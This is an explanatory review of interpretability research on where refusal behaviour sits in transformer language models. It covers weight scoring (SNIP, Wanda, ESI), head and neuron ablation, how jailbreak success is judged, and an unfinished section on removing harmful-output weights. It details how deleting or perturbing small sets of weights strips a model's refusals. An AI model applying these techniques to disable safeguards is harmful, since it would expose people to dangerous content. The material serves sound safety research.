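# Where Safety Behaviour Sits Inside Language Models, and What Our Partial Knowledge Means for Precise Safety Fixes

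## What safety behaviour is, and what it would mean to locate it

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by doing arithmetic with billions of numbers set during training. A model fresh from its first training on internet text will often explain how to commit a crime as readily as how to bake bread. Developers therefore train it further to avoid causing harm. Its safety behaviour is what it then does to avoid harm, which in practice mostly means refusing requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that most studies of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, treat safety and refusal as the same thing, though other researchers increasingly question this.

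Suppose a hospital complains that a model refuses to tell its nurses the largest safe dose of a common painkiller. The developer wants to end that refusal without changing anything else. The model should still turn away someone who asks how to poison a relative, and it should write code and summarise letters as before. Training on a few hundred corrected answers will probably remove the refusal, but it can adjust every number in the model, and the developer can only find out what else changed by testing. A narrower repair would adjust only the numbers that produce the refusal, but the developer would first have to know which ones they are.

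Nobody can yet say with confidence where safety behaviour sits inside a language model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, found no reliable set of tools for removing specific information cleanly. Editing methods at the time all depended on attributing a capability to a few components, and the attribution techniques were not robust. Researchers have since proposed much more detailed maps, but Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), who offer one in *From Detection to Refusal*, still describe the internal mechanisms of safety as poorly understood.

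### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B (a small 2023 model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. A layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Neither block replaces the vector that comes in. Each computes an update and adds it, so that every token position carries a running total through the network: the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, write one layer as

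$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the total that reaches layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the total once the attention update has gone in. (The formula leaves out some normalisation steps, which rescale the totals.) Over the whole stack, the final vector is the original token vector plus the sum of all the updates. This is why one can sensibly ask what a single component contributed. It is also why the answer is slippery: take one update out, and every later component works on a different total, so its own update changes too.

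An attention block consists of heads that work in parallel, 32 to a layer in Llama 2 7B. Each head has three matrices that turn the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. An output matrix then maps the average back into the residual stream. Heads are thus the parts that carry information from one word to another. Chu and colleagues compare pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as *bomb* and *model*, and pick out the heads whose attention to that position grows most when the word is harmful.

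The MLP handles each position separately. In its plain form, it multiplies the vector by an "up" matrix, which lengthens it (to 11,008 numbers in Llama 2 7B), passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a "down" matrix to return it to its original length. Each intermediate number belongs to one neuron. A row of the up matrix determines what the neuron responds to, and a column of the down matrix determines what it adds to the stream. Since a neuron has no access to other positions, Chu and colleagues conclude that neurons cannot detect which word of a prompt is harmful and can only transform signals already in the stream. This is slightly too strong, because a neuron at the position of the word *bomb* can respond to that word, but it holds when the harm lies in a combination of words. Barez and colleagues point out that individual neurons often respond to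 several seemingly unrelated concepts, so switching one off may affect more than refusal.

Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, replace the single MLP in a layer with many parallel MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Safety in these mixture-of-experts models could depend on which experts the router selects as well as on what those experts compute.

The entries of all these matrices, and of the router, are the model's parameters, or weights, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes with these weights for a particular text, including the residual stream, the attention pattern and the output of each neuron. A developer can change a weight once and ship the result, whereas changing activations usually requires an extra step every time the model runs. Changing weights also changes activations.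 When Chu and colleagues multiply a head's output matrix by a constant, the head's contribution to the residual stream grows by the same factor for any given input.

### How refusal gets into a model

Developers do most safety training after pretraining, and they combine several methods (Li, Su and colleagues, *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, 2026; *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, 2026). In supervised fine-tuning, they collect harmful requests paired with suitable refusals and adjust the model's parameters until the refusals become likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Direct preference optimisation uses the same sort of comparisons without the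 second model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline.

In their standard forms, these methods specify what the model should output but not which weights should change. The location of refusal in the model is a by-product of the optimisation, so researchers have to search for it.

### How researchers measure it

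To test whether a change has affected a model's safety, researchers give the model a fixed set of harmful prompts. AdvBench, a common choice, has 520 short instructions. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used 420 of them to find safety-critical weights and kept 100 for the test. HarmBench pairs a list of harmful behaviours with a classifier for the answers. WildJailbreak has far more prompts, many of which use disguises that real users have tried, and it also includes harmless requests that look harmful. A judge (a person, a list of phrases or another language model) then marks whether each answer is a success for the attacker. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts that the judge marks as successes, so a lower rate indicates a safer model.

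An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how the answers are judged. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked the usual phrases of refusal. This test is easy to run and repeat, but as Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, an answer can avoid every such phrase and still contain nothing of use to a wrongdoer. One data set in Mu's comparison holds 330 answers to jailbreak prompts, selected to exclude explicit refusals. A phrase list would presumably count nearly all of them as successes, but human labellers counted 73, or 22%.

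Judges that assess content match human judgements more closely, but they still disagree with one another. On a second set of 400 answers, Mu found that HarmBench's classifier was 88.3% accurate and that JADES, a method that splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores each one, was 92.3% accurate. Errors can also be biased in one direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, agreed with human raters on 92 of 97 answers, and that all five errors counted failed attacks as successes.

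Changing the judge seems to affect models' rankings less than their absolute rates. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applied a keyword judge and a language-model judge to 79 models and found different absolute rates, but a rank correlation of 0.87. This gives some support for comparing models within one study, but none for comparing one paper's 40% with another's 55%.

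Even within a study, a judge can err at different rates on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate of success, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet it gives an average of 60% for one and 46% for the other. The trap is a serious one for anybody who removes weights. A damaged model may produce babble, babble contains no refusal phrases, and a phrase list will record it as a jailbreak. Classifiers are not immune: Chouldechova and colleagues mention a team whose judge flagged answers that consisted solely of placeholder tokens, until the team filtered them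 out.

The prompts can also be misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts that included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering that request should not count as a safety failure.

### The size of the piece

A researcher who can tell when refusal has weakened must still decide how large a piece of the model to test. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that can work with weights, neurons, heads, layers or a mixture of them. Other researchers look for low-rank parts of a weight matrix, which act along only a few independent directions. These matter in practice because LoRA, a popular and efficient fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank correction to them. Others look for a direction in activation space. Chu and colleagues, for instance, average a layer's residual stream over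 refusals and over helpful answers, and take the difference as that layer's refusal direction.

| Unit | What one unit is | Number in Llama 2 7B | A search that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | One entry of a matrix | About 6.7 billion | Wei and colleagues |
| Neuron | One MLP unit; in some papers, any row or column of a weight matrix | 352,256 MLP units | Chu and colleagues |
| Attention head | The query, key, value and output matrices of one head | 1,024 | Chu and colleagues |
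| Layer | An attention block with its MLP | 32 | SafeLayer, which Li and colleagues re-examined |
| Low-rank part | One independent component of a weight matrix | Up to 4,096 per matrix | Wei and colleagues |
| Direction | A line through activation space | No fixed number | Chu and colleagues |

Wei and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so their percentages can't be compared with other papers' percentages of MLP units. A result for components of one size also doesn't settle what a search at another size would find. If the weights behind refusal were spread thinly across every attention head, a search over individual weights could find them while a search for "safety heads" found none. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) notes that some studies place safety neurons in the MLPs and others in the attention layers, and a mismatch of this kind may be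 the reason.

### What a usable safety region would have to satisfy

A safety region is a subset of a model's parameters that researchers claim controls safety behaviour. Li and colleagues found no agreed definition of such a region and set out three criteria it should meet.

Reliability means that constraining or modifying the region produces a corresponding change in how the model handles safety-related requests. For example, setting a candidate region of 10,000 weights to zero might make a model give bomb-making instructions that it used to refuse. Locality means that the same intervention does not affect the model's other abilities. In the example, the model would still solve as many algebra problems as before. Convergent identifiability means that the search finds the same region whichever safety data set it starts from, even when the sets cover different kinds of harm. In the example,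 a search with prompts about fraud and a search with prompts about weapons would both return the same 10,000 weights.

According to Li and colleagues, earlier work had mostly checked reliability and locality to some extent but had not tested convergence. They tested four methods and found no region that stayed stable across data sets.

Wei and colleagues explain that perfect locality may be unattainable because much of what a model does when it refuses a request relies on ordinary language ability. To decline a request for help with fraud, for example, a model must first work out that the user wants a list of steps, then recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and then compose a suitable reply. They therefore rank weights once on harmful prompts with refusals and once on ordinary instructions, and remove from the safety list any weights that also rank high on the ordinary instructions.

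Convergent identifiability is the most demanding of the criteria, and some repairs may not need it. A model might refuse requests about fraud and requests about weapons through separate mechanisms. It would then have no single safety region, but a developer could still target one of the mechanisms. The criterion matters when a developer finds a region using one set of prompts and freezes its weights to protect safety in general. Without convergence, there is little reason to expect the frozen weights to protect against harms outside that set.

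### Necessary, sufficient or merely correlated

Disputes about safety regions largely concern what relation an experiment has established between a component and refusal. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Ablation tests necessity. To test sufficiency, they suggest running the model on an input that lacks the relevant information, inserting the component's activation from a run that had it, and checking whether the behaviour appears. Yu and colleagues test both properties more literally by running the model with only the candidate circuit active, and then with only that circuit switched off.

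Correlation is easier to find than causation. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that uses a component's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. High accuracy shows that the component carries this information, but the model may not use it when refusing. For example, an attention head might register that a prompt mentions explosives but only help keep an answer about quarrying on topic. Gradient-based scores, which estimate how much the output would change if a weight changed slightly, are closer to a causal test. However, in their survey *Interpretation Meets Safety*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) caution that these scores may not capture causal relations adequately, and call knocking out a component the more direct approach.

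Knockout experiments can also mislead. Deleting the table that turns tokens into vectors stops the model from refusing, but it also destroys everything else the model can do, so the table is useless as a target even though refusal depends on it. Heavy damage anywhere may have a similar effect, so a careful experiment needs a control. Chu and colleagues compare removing their chosen heads and neurons with removing the same number at random, averaged over ten draws. Redundancy causes the opposite error. If either of two heads is sufficient to trigger a refusal, removing one changes nothing, so a test that removes one head at a time will miss both.

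A structure can also be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being the only one that can. Barez and colleagues note that a direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only structure that represents refusal, and others may remain undiscovered. They also warn that identifying a mechanism and confirming it with causal tests does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour.

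A developer who wants to add a missing refusal needs a component whose activity is sufficient to cause it. Removing an unwanted refusal requires finding a component that is necessary for it. In the hospital's case, that component must also be unnecessary for the model's other refusals. An ablation scored only on AdvBench cannot show that a component meets both conditions, because AdvBench does not include nurses' questions about painkillers.

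## Removing or disturbing weights to find what refusal depends on

Llama 2 7B has about 6.7 billion weights, far too many to delete one at a time and test the model after each deletion. Researchers instead estimate the effect of each deletion with a formula that takes little compute, rank the weights by that estimate, and test the model with only the top-ranked weights deleted. The choice of formula therefore strongly influences where refusal appears to be.

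### Scoring a weight

Wei and colleagues use two formulas from pruning that score how much a network needs each weight. Pruning shrinks a network by deleting the lowest-scoring weights. To find what refusal depends on, they compute the scores on refusals and delete the highest-scoring weights instead.

One of the formulas, SNIP, starts from the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a given answer. For a harmful prompt paired with a refusal, the loss is

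$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{prompt})$$

so it is low when the model gives the refusal a high probability. Setting a weight $W_{ij}$ to zero means changing it by $-W_{ij}$. If the loss behaves like a straight line over that distance, then

$$\mathcal{L}(W_{ij}=0) - \mathcal{L}(W) \approx -W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

and the size of this estimate is the SNIP score:

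$$I_{ij} = \left| W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

A single backward pass gives the derivative for every weight. A weight of 0.02 with a derivative of 5 scores 0.1, while a weight 25 times larger, at 0.5, scores only 0.005 if its derivative is 0.01.

Wei and colleagues average the score over 128 pairs of prompts and answers, taking the absolute value for each pair first. Otherwise, the effects of a weight that makes one refusal more likely and another less likely might cancel out. But taking the absolute value removes the direction of the effect, so deleting a high-scoring weight could even strengthen refusal. The straight-line estimate also covers only one weight at a time, while the experiments delete up to 200 million together. The score can therefore only be used to choose which weights to test by deletion.

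The other formula, Wanda, needs no derivatives. A layer multiplies its weight matrix $W$ by its inputs $X$. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero changes only the layer's $i$-th output, and changes it at each token position by $W_{ij}$ times the $j$-th input. The total size of that change is

$$I_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the length of the vector of all values that input $j$ takes. Wei and colleagues count only the values at positions in the answer. For one weight the formula is exact, but it stops at the layer's own output. A weight can change that output a great deal without making any difference to whether the model refuses.

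### Subtracting the weights that everything needs

Wei and colleagues' 2024 experiments on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 are the starting point for most later work. When they deleted the weights with the highest safety scores from the 7B model, it stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six standard yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Random guessing would average roughly 0.38. The model had lost everything the tests measure, so we can learn very little about safety from the fact that it stopped refusing.

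Their remedy is to drop from the safety list any weight that also ranks high on ordinary instructions, from which they have filtered out anything related to safety. If $S^s(q)$ is the set of weights in the top $q$% for refusals and $S^u(p)$ the set in the top $p$% for ordinary answers, the candidates are

$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) - S^u(p)$$

that is, the weights in the first set that are not in the second. The best results came with $p$ and $q$ close together, between 3 and 9.

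After the subtraction, deleting less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from near zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. With less than 1% deleted, the model still refused most plain harmful requests (the attack success rate was typically under 30%), but it almost always complied when an attacker added an optimised string of characters to the prompt or sampled several answers.

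They repeated the experiment with low-rank parts of each matrix. A singular value decomposition splits a layer's output on refusals into independent directions, ordered by how much of the output each accounts for, and a second one does the same for ordinary answers. The part to delete is

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s W$$

where $\Pi^s$ keeps the directions that matter most for refusals and $I - \Pi^u$ discards whatever lies along those that matter for ordinary answers. Fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, about 2.5%, were enough to undo most refusals.

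How much utility survived depends on the run. An accuracy of 0.5 sounds close to 0.58, but measured from the level of guessing it is a loss of about two fifths. One of the low-rank deletions gives cleaner evidence: accuracy remained at 0.58 while the ASR on plain requests reached 71%. Something in the matrices therefore matters much more to refusal than to these six tests. It does not follow that the deleted part matters only to refusal, since the tests include no long answers, code or mathematics. (Nor did freezing the high-scoring weights do much to protect refusal during later fine-tuning.)

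Wei and colleagues also scored the weights using only the opening judgement of each refusal, such as "I am sorry". Deleting weights based on these scores worked about as well as deleting them based on whole refusals. The search may therefore be finding only what makes a model begin a refusal, rather than everything that makes it avoid harm.

### Expected Safety Impact

SNIP measures how well a model predicts particular refusals. A model that declines in different words can have a high loss and be perfectly safe. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, replace the loss with a direct measure of safety:

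$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,s(y)\,]$$

Here $\theta$ is the full set of model weights, $x$ is a harmful prompt, $y$ is an answer the model generates, and $s(y)$ is the probability a judge model assigns to $y$ being safe. $S$ is the average of $s(y)$ over the model's answers.

The difficulty is to find out how $S$ changes with each weight. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves every token that the model picks the same, so the judge sees an identical answer and the derivative is zero; occasionally a pick flips, and the answer jumps. Qi and colleagues smooth this out by replacing each chosen token with a mixture of tokens,

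$$\tilde{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{l+g}{\tau}\right)$$

where $l$ is the model's list of scores for all tokens, $g$ is random noise that plays the part of sampling, and $\tau$ is a small number that puts nearly all the mixture on one token. The mixture shifts smoothly as the weights change. The judge has to be differentiable too, since the calculation runs backwards from its verdict, through the mixture, to the weights. A human rater or a list of phrases could not take its place. Qi and colleagues use Llama Guard 3, and a matrix matches the tokens that its vocabulary shares with the tested model's. Switching to a different judge, GPTfuzz, barely changed the results on most models.

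The Expected Safety Impact (ESI) of a weight is then

$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_i} S(\theta)\,\right|$$

The derivative measures how much safety changes per unit of movement in the weight, and $\sigma$, a standard deviation, is a proxy for how far the weight is likely to move. SNIP in effect assumes that each weight moves to zero. Ranking by the derivative alone assumes that all weights move equally far. ESI assumes that weights move further where their initial values are more spread out, which is plausible for fine-tuning but not obvious.

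Qi and colleagues' definition also does not specify which group of weights $\sigma$ describes. It must describe a group, because a single weight in a finished model has one value and no spread. If the group is the matrix containing the weight, $\sigma$ does not affect the ranking within a matrix, only how one matrix ranks against another. Any claim that safety sits in one kind of matrix more than another would then depend partly on this choice.

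To test the score, they added random noise to the top-ranked weights and measured how often the model then complied with harmful requests. They ranked the weights with prompts from AdvBench and tested on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, so the effect had to carry over to new prompts. These are the HarmBench results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, whose ASR without noise was 15.3%:

| How the weights were chosen | ASR, 0.1% disturbed | ASR, 1% disturbed | ASR, 5% disturbed |
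|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.3% | 15.6% | 16.5% |
| Safety neurons | 24.5% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Derivative alone | 26.2% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Wanda | 27.5% | 36.8% | 45.6% |
| SNIP | 28.2% | 37.6% | 47.8% |
| ESI | 42.4% | 59.1% | 62.0% |

ESI performed best on all eight models in the study, which ranged from 8 to 235 billion parameters. The random row shows that adding noise just anywhere in the model would not have had the same effect.

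Qi and colleagues report no score for general ability under the noise, so their test establishes reliability but not locality. Their grading partly makes up for this. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance with the request, counted as a success. Incoherent text should not earn a 5, so a model that fully complies with 59% of harmful requests must still be able to write coherently. The grading does not show whether the model kept other abilities, such as arithmetic.

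The size of ESI's lead also calls for caution. SNIP estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero, which this experiment never did. As Qi and colleagues describe it, their SNIP baseline also ranks weights on safety prompts only, without the subtraction that made the method useful in 2024. Finally, noise centred on zero is as likely to push a weight in the safer direction as in the other. If the straight-line estimate behind ESI captured the full effect, safety should have risen about as often as it fell. It fell in every model, so the damage must come largely from effects that the estimate leaves out, and ESI does not fully explain why refusal is sensitive to the weights it finds.

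### Heads, neurons and layers

Other searches work with larger parts of the model. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, switch off attention heads. Their more effective method multiplies a head's query or key matrix by a number close to zero. All comparisons between tokens then give nearly the same result, so the head averages evenly over the text so far instead of picking out the words that matter. For each harmful prompt, they do this to every head in turn and measure how far the model's output probabilities move, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). They then disable the head that caused the largest shift and generate an answer.

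Removing one attention head, which could differ for each prompt, raised the average attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 2 7B chat from 4% to 64% while changing about 0.006% of the parameters. On Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama, the ASR rose from 27% to 55%. Zhou and colleagues also computed a version of the score over a whole data set and found a single head in the Llama model whose removal raised the ASR to 72%.

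Shrinking a head's value matrix, so that the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, consistently had a weaker effect than flattening its attention. Both methods remove the head's normal contribution, so that loss alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A head with flattened attention still writes an average to the stream, unlike the input the later layers received in training. This unfamiliar signal may cause some of the lost refusals.

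How researchers choose the heads also matters. Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 1,024 heads in the same model, and more than half of the probes could tell harmful from harmless prompts with over 95% accuracy. Yet for the same rise in ASR, deleting the 10 to 300 heads with the best probes lowered the model's accuracy more than deleting individual weights did. Most heads carry information about harm, but the model evidently relies on few of them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by using the refusal direction to choose which heads to disable.

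Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, search attention and MLPs together. Their "neuron" is any row or column of a weight matrix. They score it by how far the output of its layer moves when they set it to zero, and call it a safety neuron if the movement exceeds a threshold for every prompt in a harmful set. They then deactivated about 0.5% of all neurons in each of three models:

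| Model | Average ASR before | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off | Average capability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% | 36.5 → 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 19.0% | 21.9% | 82.8% | 70.6 → 67.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 36.7% | 38.6% | 86.5% | 51.4 → 50.3 |

Capability here is the average score on a general-knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems, a harder check than the one Wei and colleagues used. In Llama 2, 77% of the safety neurons were in attention. Safety neurons near the input mattered most. Switching off those in the first 10 layers of Llama 2 or Mistral, or the first 16 of Llama 3, was enough to cause a near-complete breakdown, whereas switching them off from the last layer backwards had no such effect until almost all were off. Safety neurons found with prompts in one language overlapped by less than 30% with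 those found in another, so even a successful search in English may miss much of what produces a refusal in Thai.

When Zhao and colleagues set weights to zero in Llama 3 8B, the ASR on HarmBench prompts rose from 7% to 96%. When Qi and colleagues used the same kind of score to choose 1% of the parameters and added noise to them, the ASR rose from 15.3% to only 28.5%. The interventions differed, and a keyword judge is more lenient than one that requires full compliance. The two groups may also have selected different neurons. In any case, the strength of a "safety neuron" in one laboratory's test does not carry over to another's.

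Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, add safety to a model instead of removing it. They use direct preference optimisation to train a safe copy of an instruction-following model, then run both models on the same text. They score each MLP neuron by the typical difference between its activations in the two models. Then, as the original model generates text, they replace the activations of its top-scoring neurons at every token with those from the safe copy. Replacing the activations of 20,000 neurons (2.9% to 5.7% of the MLP neurons, depending on the model) recovered over 90% of the safe copy's safety score. Doing the same with an equal number of random neurons, matched layer by layer, had no effect.

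This is good evidence that the neurons' activity is sufficient for safer answers. It is much weaker evidence about location, because Chen and colleagues trained the safe copy with a method that only learns to scale activations up or down, and applied it only to the MLPs. Attention weights could not change, so the training could not put safety there. The neurons were mostly in the deep layers in Llama 2 and Mistral, and mostly in the first and last layers in Gemma.

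Many of the same neurons also scored highly when Chen and colleagues trained for helpfulness instead. The two lists shared roughly 15,000 neurons. In all three models, copying these neurons' activations from the helpful version into the safe version made the safe version more helpful and less safe. A developer who freezes or edits such neurons for the sake of one quality should expect to affect the other.

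At the coarsest level, Shen Li and others used a model's hidden representations to identify certain whole layers that they propose are critical for safety. Zhao and colleagues object that earlier layer-level searches attribute nearly 10% of a model's parameters to safety, too many for a precise intervention.

### When the refusal changes but the model still does not comply

All these experiments infer something about refusal from what the model writes afterwards, and it is easy to infer too much. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026), by three researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates this most clearly.

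Their score concerns the first token of an answer, where a model tends to commit itself to a refusal ("I", "Sorry") or to compliance ("Sure", "Here"). Let $d$ be the direction in the final residual stream that raises the first group of tokens relative to the second. The score of an MLP neuron $n$ is

$$I_n = (d \cdot w_n)\,\bigl(a_n(\tilde{x}) - a_n(x)\bigr)$$

where $w_n$ is the column of the down matrix that the neuron writes into the stream, and $a_n$ is its activation. The prompt $\tilde{x}$ is the same as $x$ except for a swap of adjacent letters in the harmful keyword, which people can still read but which disrupts the model's recognition of the word. A neuron scores high if it pushes towards or away from a refusal opening and also reacts to the misspelling. Ranking all the neurons takes two runs per prompt and no derivatives.

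Researchers picked the top 50 of the 350,208 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model. All 50 were in the last seven of its 36 layers. Switching them off reduced the model's preference for refusal openings by 64%, while switching off 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Copying the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts onto six harmless ones made the model refuse all six. By the usual standards, these neurons are both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

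Liu and colleagues then read the answers to 520 AdvBench prompts. The form of the answer had changed in 80% of cases, but only three answers complied, all with disclaimers. The most common change, in 296 answers, was from a stock phrase such as "I'm unable to assist with that request" to a warning that the act was illegal and unethical. The 50 neurons control the wording of the refusal, but the decision not to help is made elsewhere in the model, and the warnings persisted even with 500 neurons turned off.

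Liu and colleagues also report a result that is hard to reconcile with this. On the 16 prompts they had used to find the neurons, the same deletion turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. The answers in that test were only 60 tokens long, and a warning without a refusal phrase may have counted as compliance, but they do not explain why the two figures differ. The larger test, in which they distinguished warnings from harmful content, seems the better guide.

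The finding casts some doubt on the earlier ablation results. The phrase list that Wei and colleagues used as a judge, or the similar keyword method of Zhao and colleagues, would probably have counted many of the 296 warnings as jailbreaks. The earlier ablations may still have changed more than the wording, since they removed far more of the model and in other places. But an ASR of 87% from a keyword judge is an upper estimate of how often the model became dangerous, and nobody knows how far it is above the true rate.

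Refusal also varied across topics. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with prompts about suicide, two thirds of the neurons were the same, but the most important neuron for refusals in general was missing from the new list. Switching off the general set changed 7 of 17 answers about suicide from hedging to outright refusal.

### Where the studies place safety

| Study | Pieces it searched | Models | Where it places safety |
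|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Single weights and low-rank parts | Llama 2 chat | Thinly spread; easier to separate from utility in MLPs |
| Zhou and colleagues | Attention heads | Llama 2 chat, Vicuna | A few heads, through their queries and keys |
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma | Deep MLPs; first and last layers in Gemma |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rows and columns of matrices | Llama 2 and 3, Mistral | Mostly attention, in early layers |
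| Shen Li and others | Whole layers | Aligned chat models | A set of critical layers |
| Qi and colleagues | Single weights | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | Value matrices and MLPs in middle layers |
| Qi and colleagues | Single weights | Mixture-of-experts models | MLP experts in late layers |
| Liu and colleagues | MLP neurons | Qwen3-4B | The last seven layers, for the wording of refusals |

These answers conflict, several of them about the same model. This is partly because the studies searched different components, but a method can also determine its result in advance in subtler ways. Wei and colleagues select the top few percent of weights in every row of every matrix, so before they subtract the utility weights, their safety region is spread evenly through the network by construction. They can still compare how much the safety and utility lists overlap in each layer. The overlap is smaller in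 MLPs, which shows that the two are easier to separate there but doesn't show that safety is concentrated there.

Liu and colleagues' score is biased towards late layers because it counts only what a neuron writes directly towards the first token, so an early neuron that acts through later ones gets little credit. Zhao and colleagues' formula for attention measures the change in the attention pattern, which depends on queries and keys but not on values, so it could hardly have identified the value matrices that Qi and colleagues found. Their MLP score measures the change in the layer's output, which is on a different scale, so the 77% to 23% split may partly reflect how the two scales compare.

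Results differ between models too, and the evidence for this is better because single studies have applied the same method to several models. Liu and colleagues found that switching off 50 neurons weakened the preference for refusal openings by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in both Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but had no effect in Gemma 2 9B. They attribute the Gemma 2 result to an extra normalisation step in that model. On Llama 3.1 8B, a derivative-based ranking found more influential neurons than their own did. Chen and colleagues also found differences between Gemma and the other models they studied, as Qi and colleagues did between dense and mixture-of-experts models, so where refusal sits in one model family is a poor guide to where it sits in another.

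Some of the conflict between these findings may be only apparent. Chu and colleagues' account of detection followed by refusal suggests that refusing takes several steps. Early attention heads might pick out the dangerous words, value matrices in the middle layers might carry that information to the end of the prompt, and late MLP neurons might choose the phrase. An experiment at any of these stages would disrupt refusal and appear to show where all of it is located. This would explain why switching off early neurons broke refusal down in one study, while switching off late ones changed little except the wording in another. It remains a conjecture, because those results come from different models and judges. Testing it would require running all the scores on one model, deleting equal numbers of weights, judging the answers by their content, and measuring ordinary ability each time. The comparison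 by Qi and colleagues comes closest, but it leaves out the measurement of ordinary ability.

The choice of which stage to edit would matter to the hospital with the painkiller question. Editing the late neurons might only replace the stock refusal with a lecture on overdoses. Editing the early heads could get the nurses their answer, but the model may also need those heads to detect requests from someone planning a poisoning.

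## Removing the weights behind harmful answers

The weights a model uses to write a harmful answer may not be the ones it uses to refuse. Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for the weights that write harmful answers in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (April 2026, revised in August). If these weights were separate from the ones used for harmless answers, a developer could delete them, and a successful jailbreak would then yield very little harmful content. But if a model wrote instructions for fraud with the same weights it uses to explain a tax form, deleting one ability would also delete the other, and developers would have to rely on refusal.

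### A score that keeps its sign

Orgad and colleagues compute the SNIP score on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, without taking the usual absolute value. A weight of 0.02 with a derivative of −5 then scores −0.1. Setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1, making the harmful answer less likely. If the derivative were +5, deleting the same weight would make the answer more likely. Orgad and colleagues therefore delete only weights with strongly negative scores, which contribute to the harmful answer.

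The tested model itself wrote the harmful answers, responding to 412 AdvBench requests with its refusals disabled. Like Wei and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues then spare any weight that also ranks high on ordinary instructions, of which they use 412. For this protected list they do take the absolute value, because a weight with a strong influence in either direction may be worth keeping.

They delete between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters. The 2024 experiments on refusal deleted up to 200 million weights from a slightly smaller model.

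For Llama 3.1 8B, the published settings imply a harmful list of about 320,000 weights, so subtracting the protected list must have removed at least three quarters of it. Most of the weights that contribute most to harmful answers apparently also matter a great deal to ordinary answers, and the method deletes only the rest.

### How far harmful output falls

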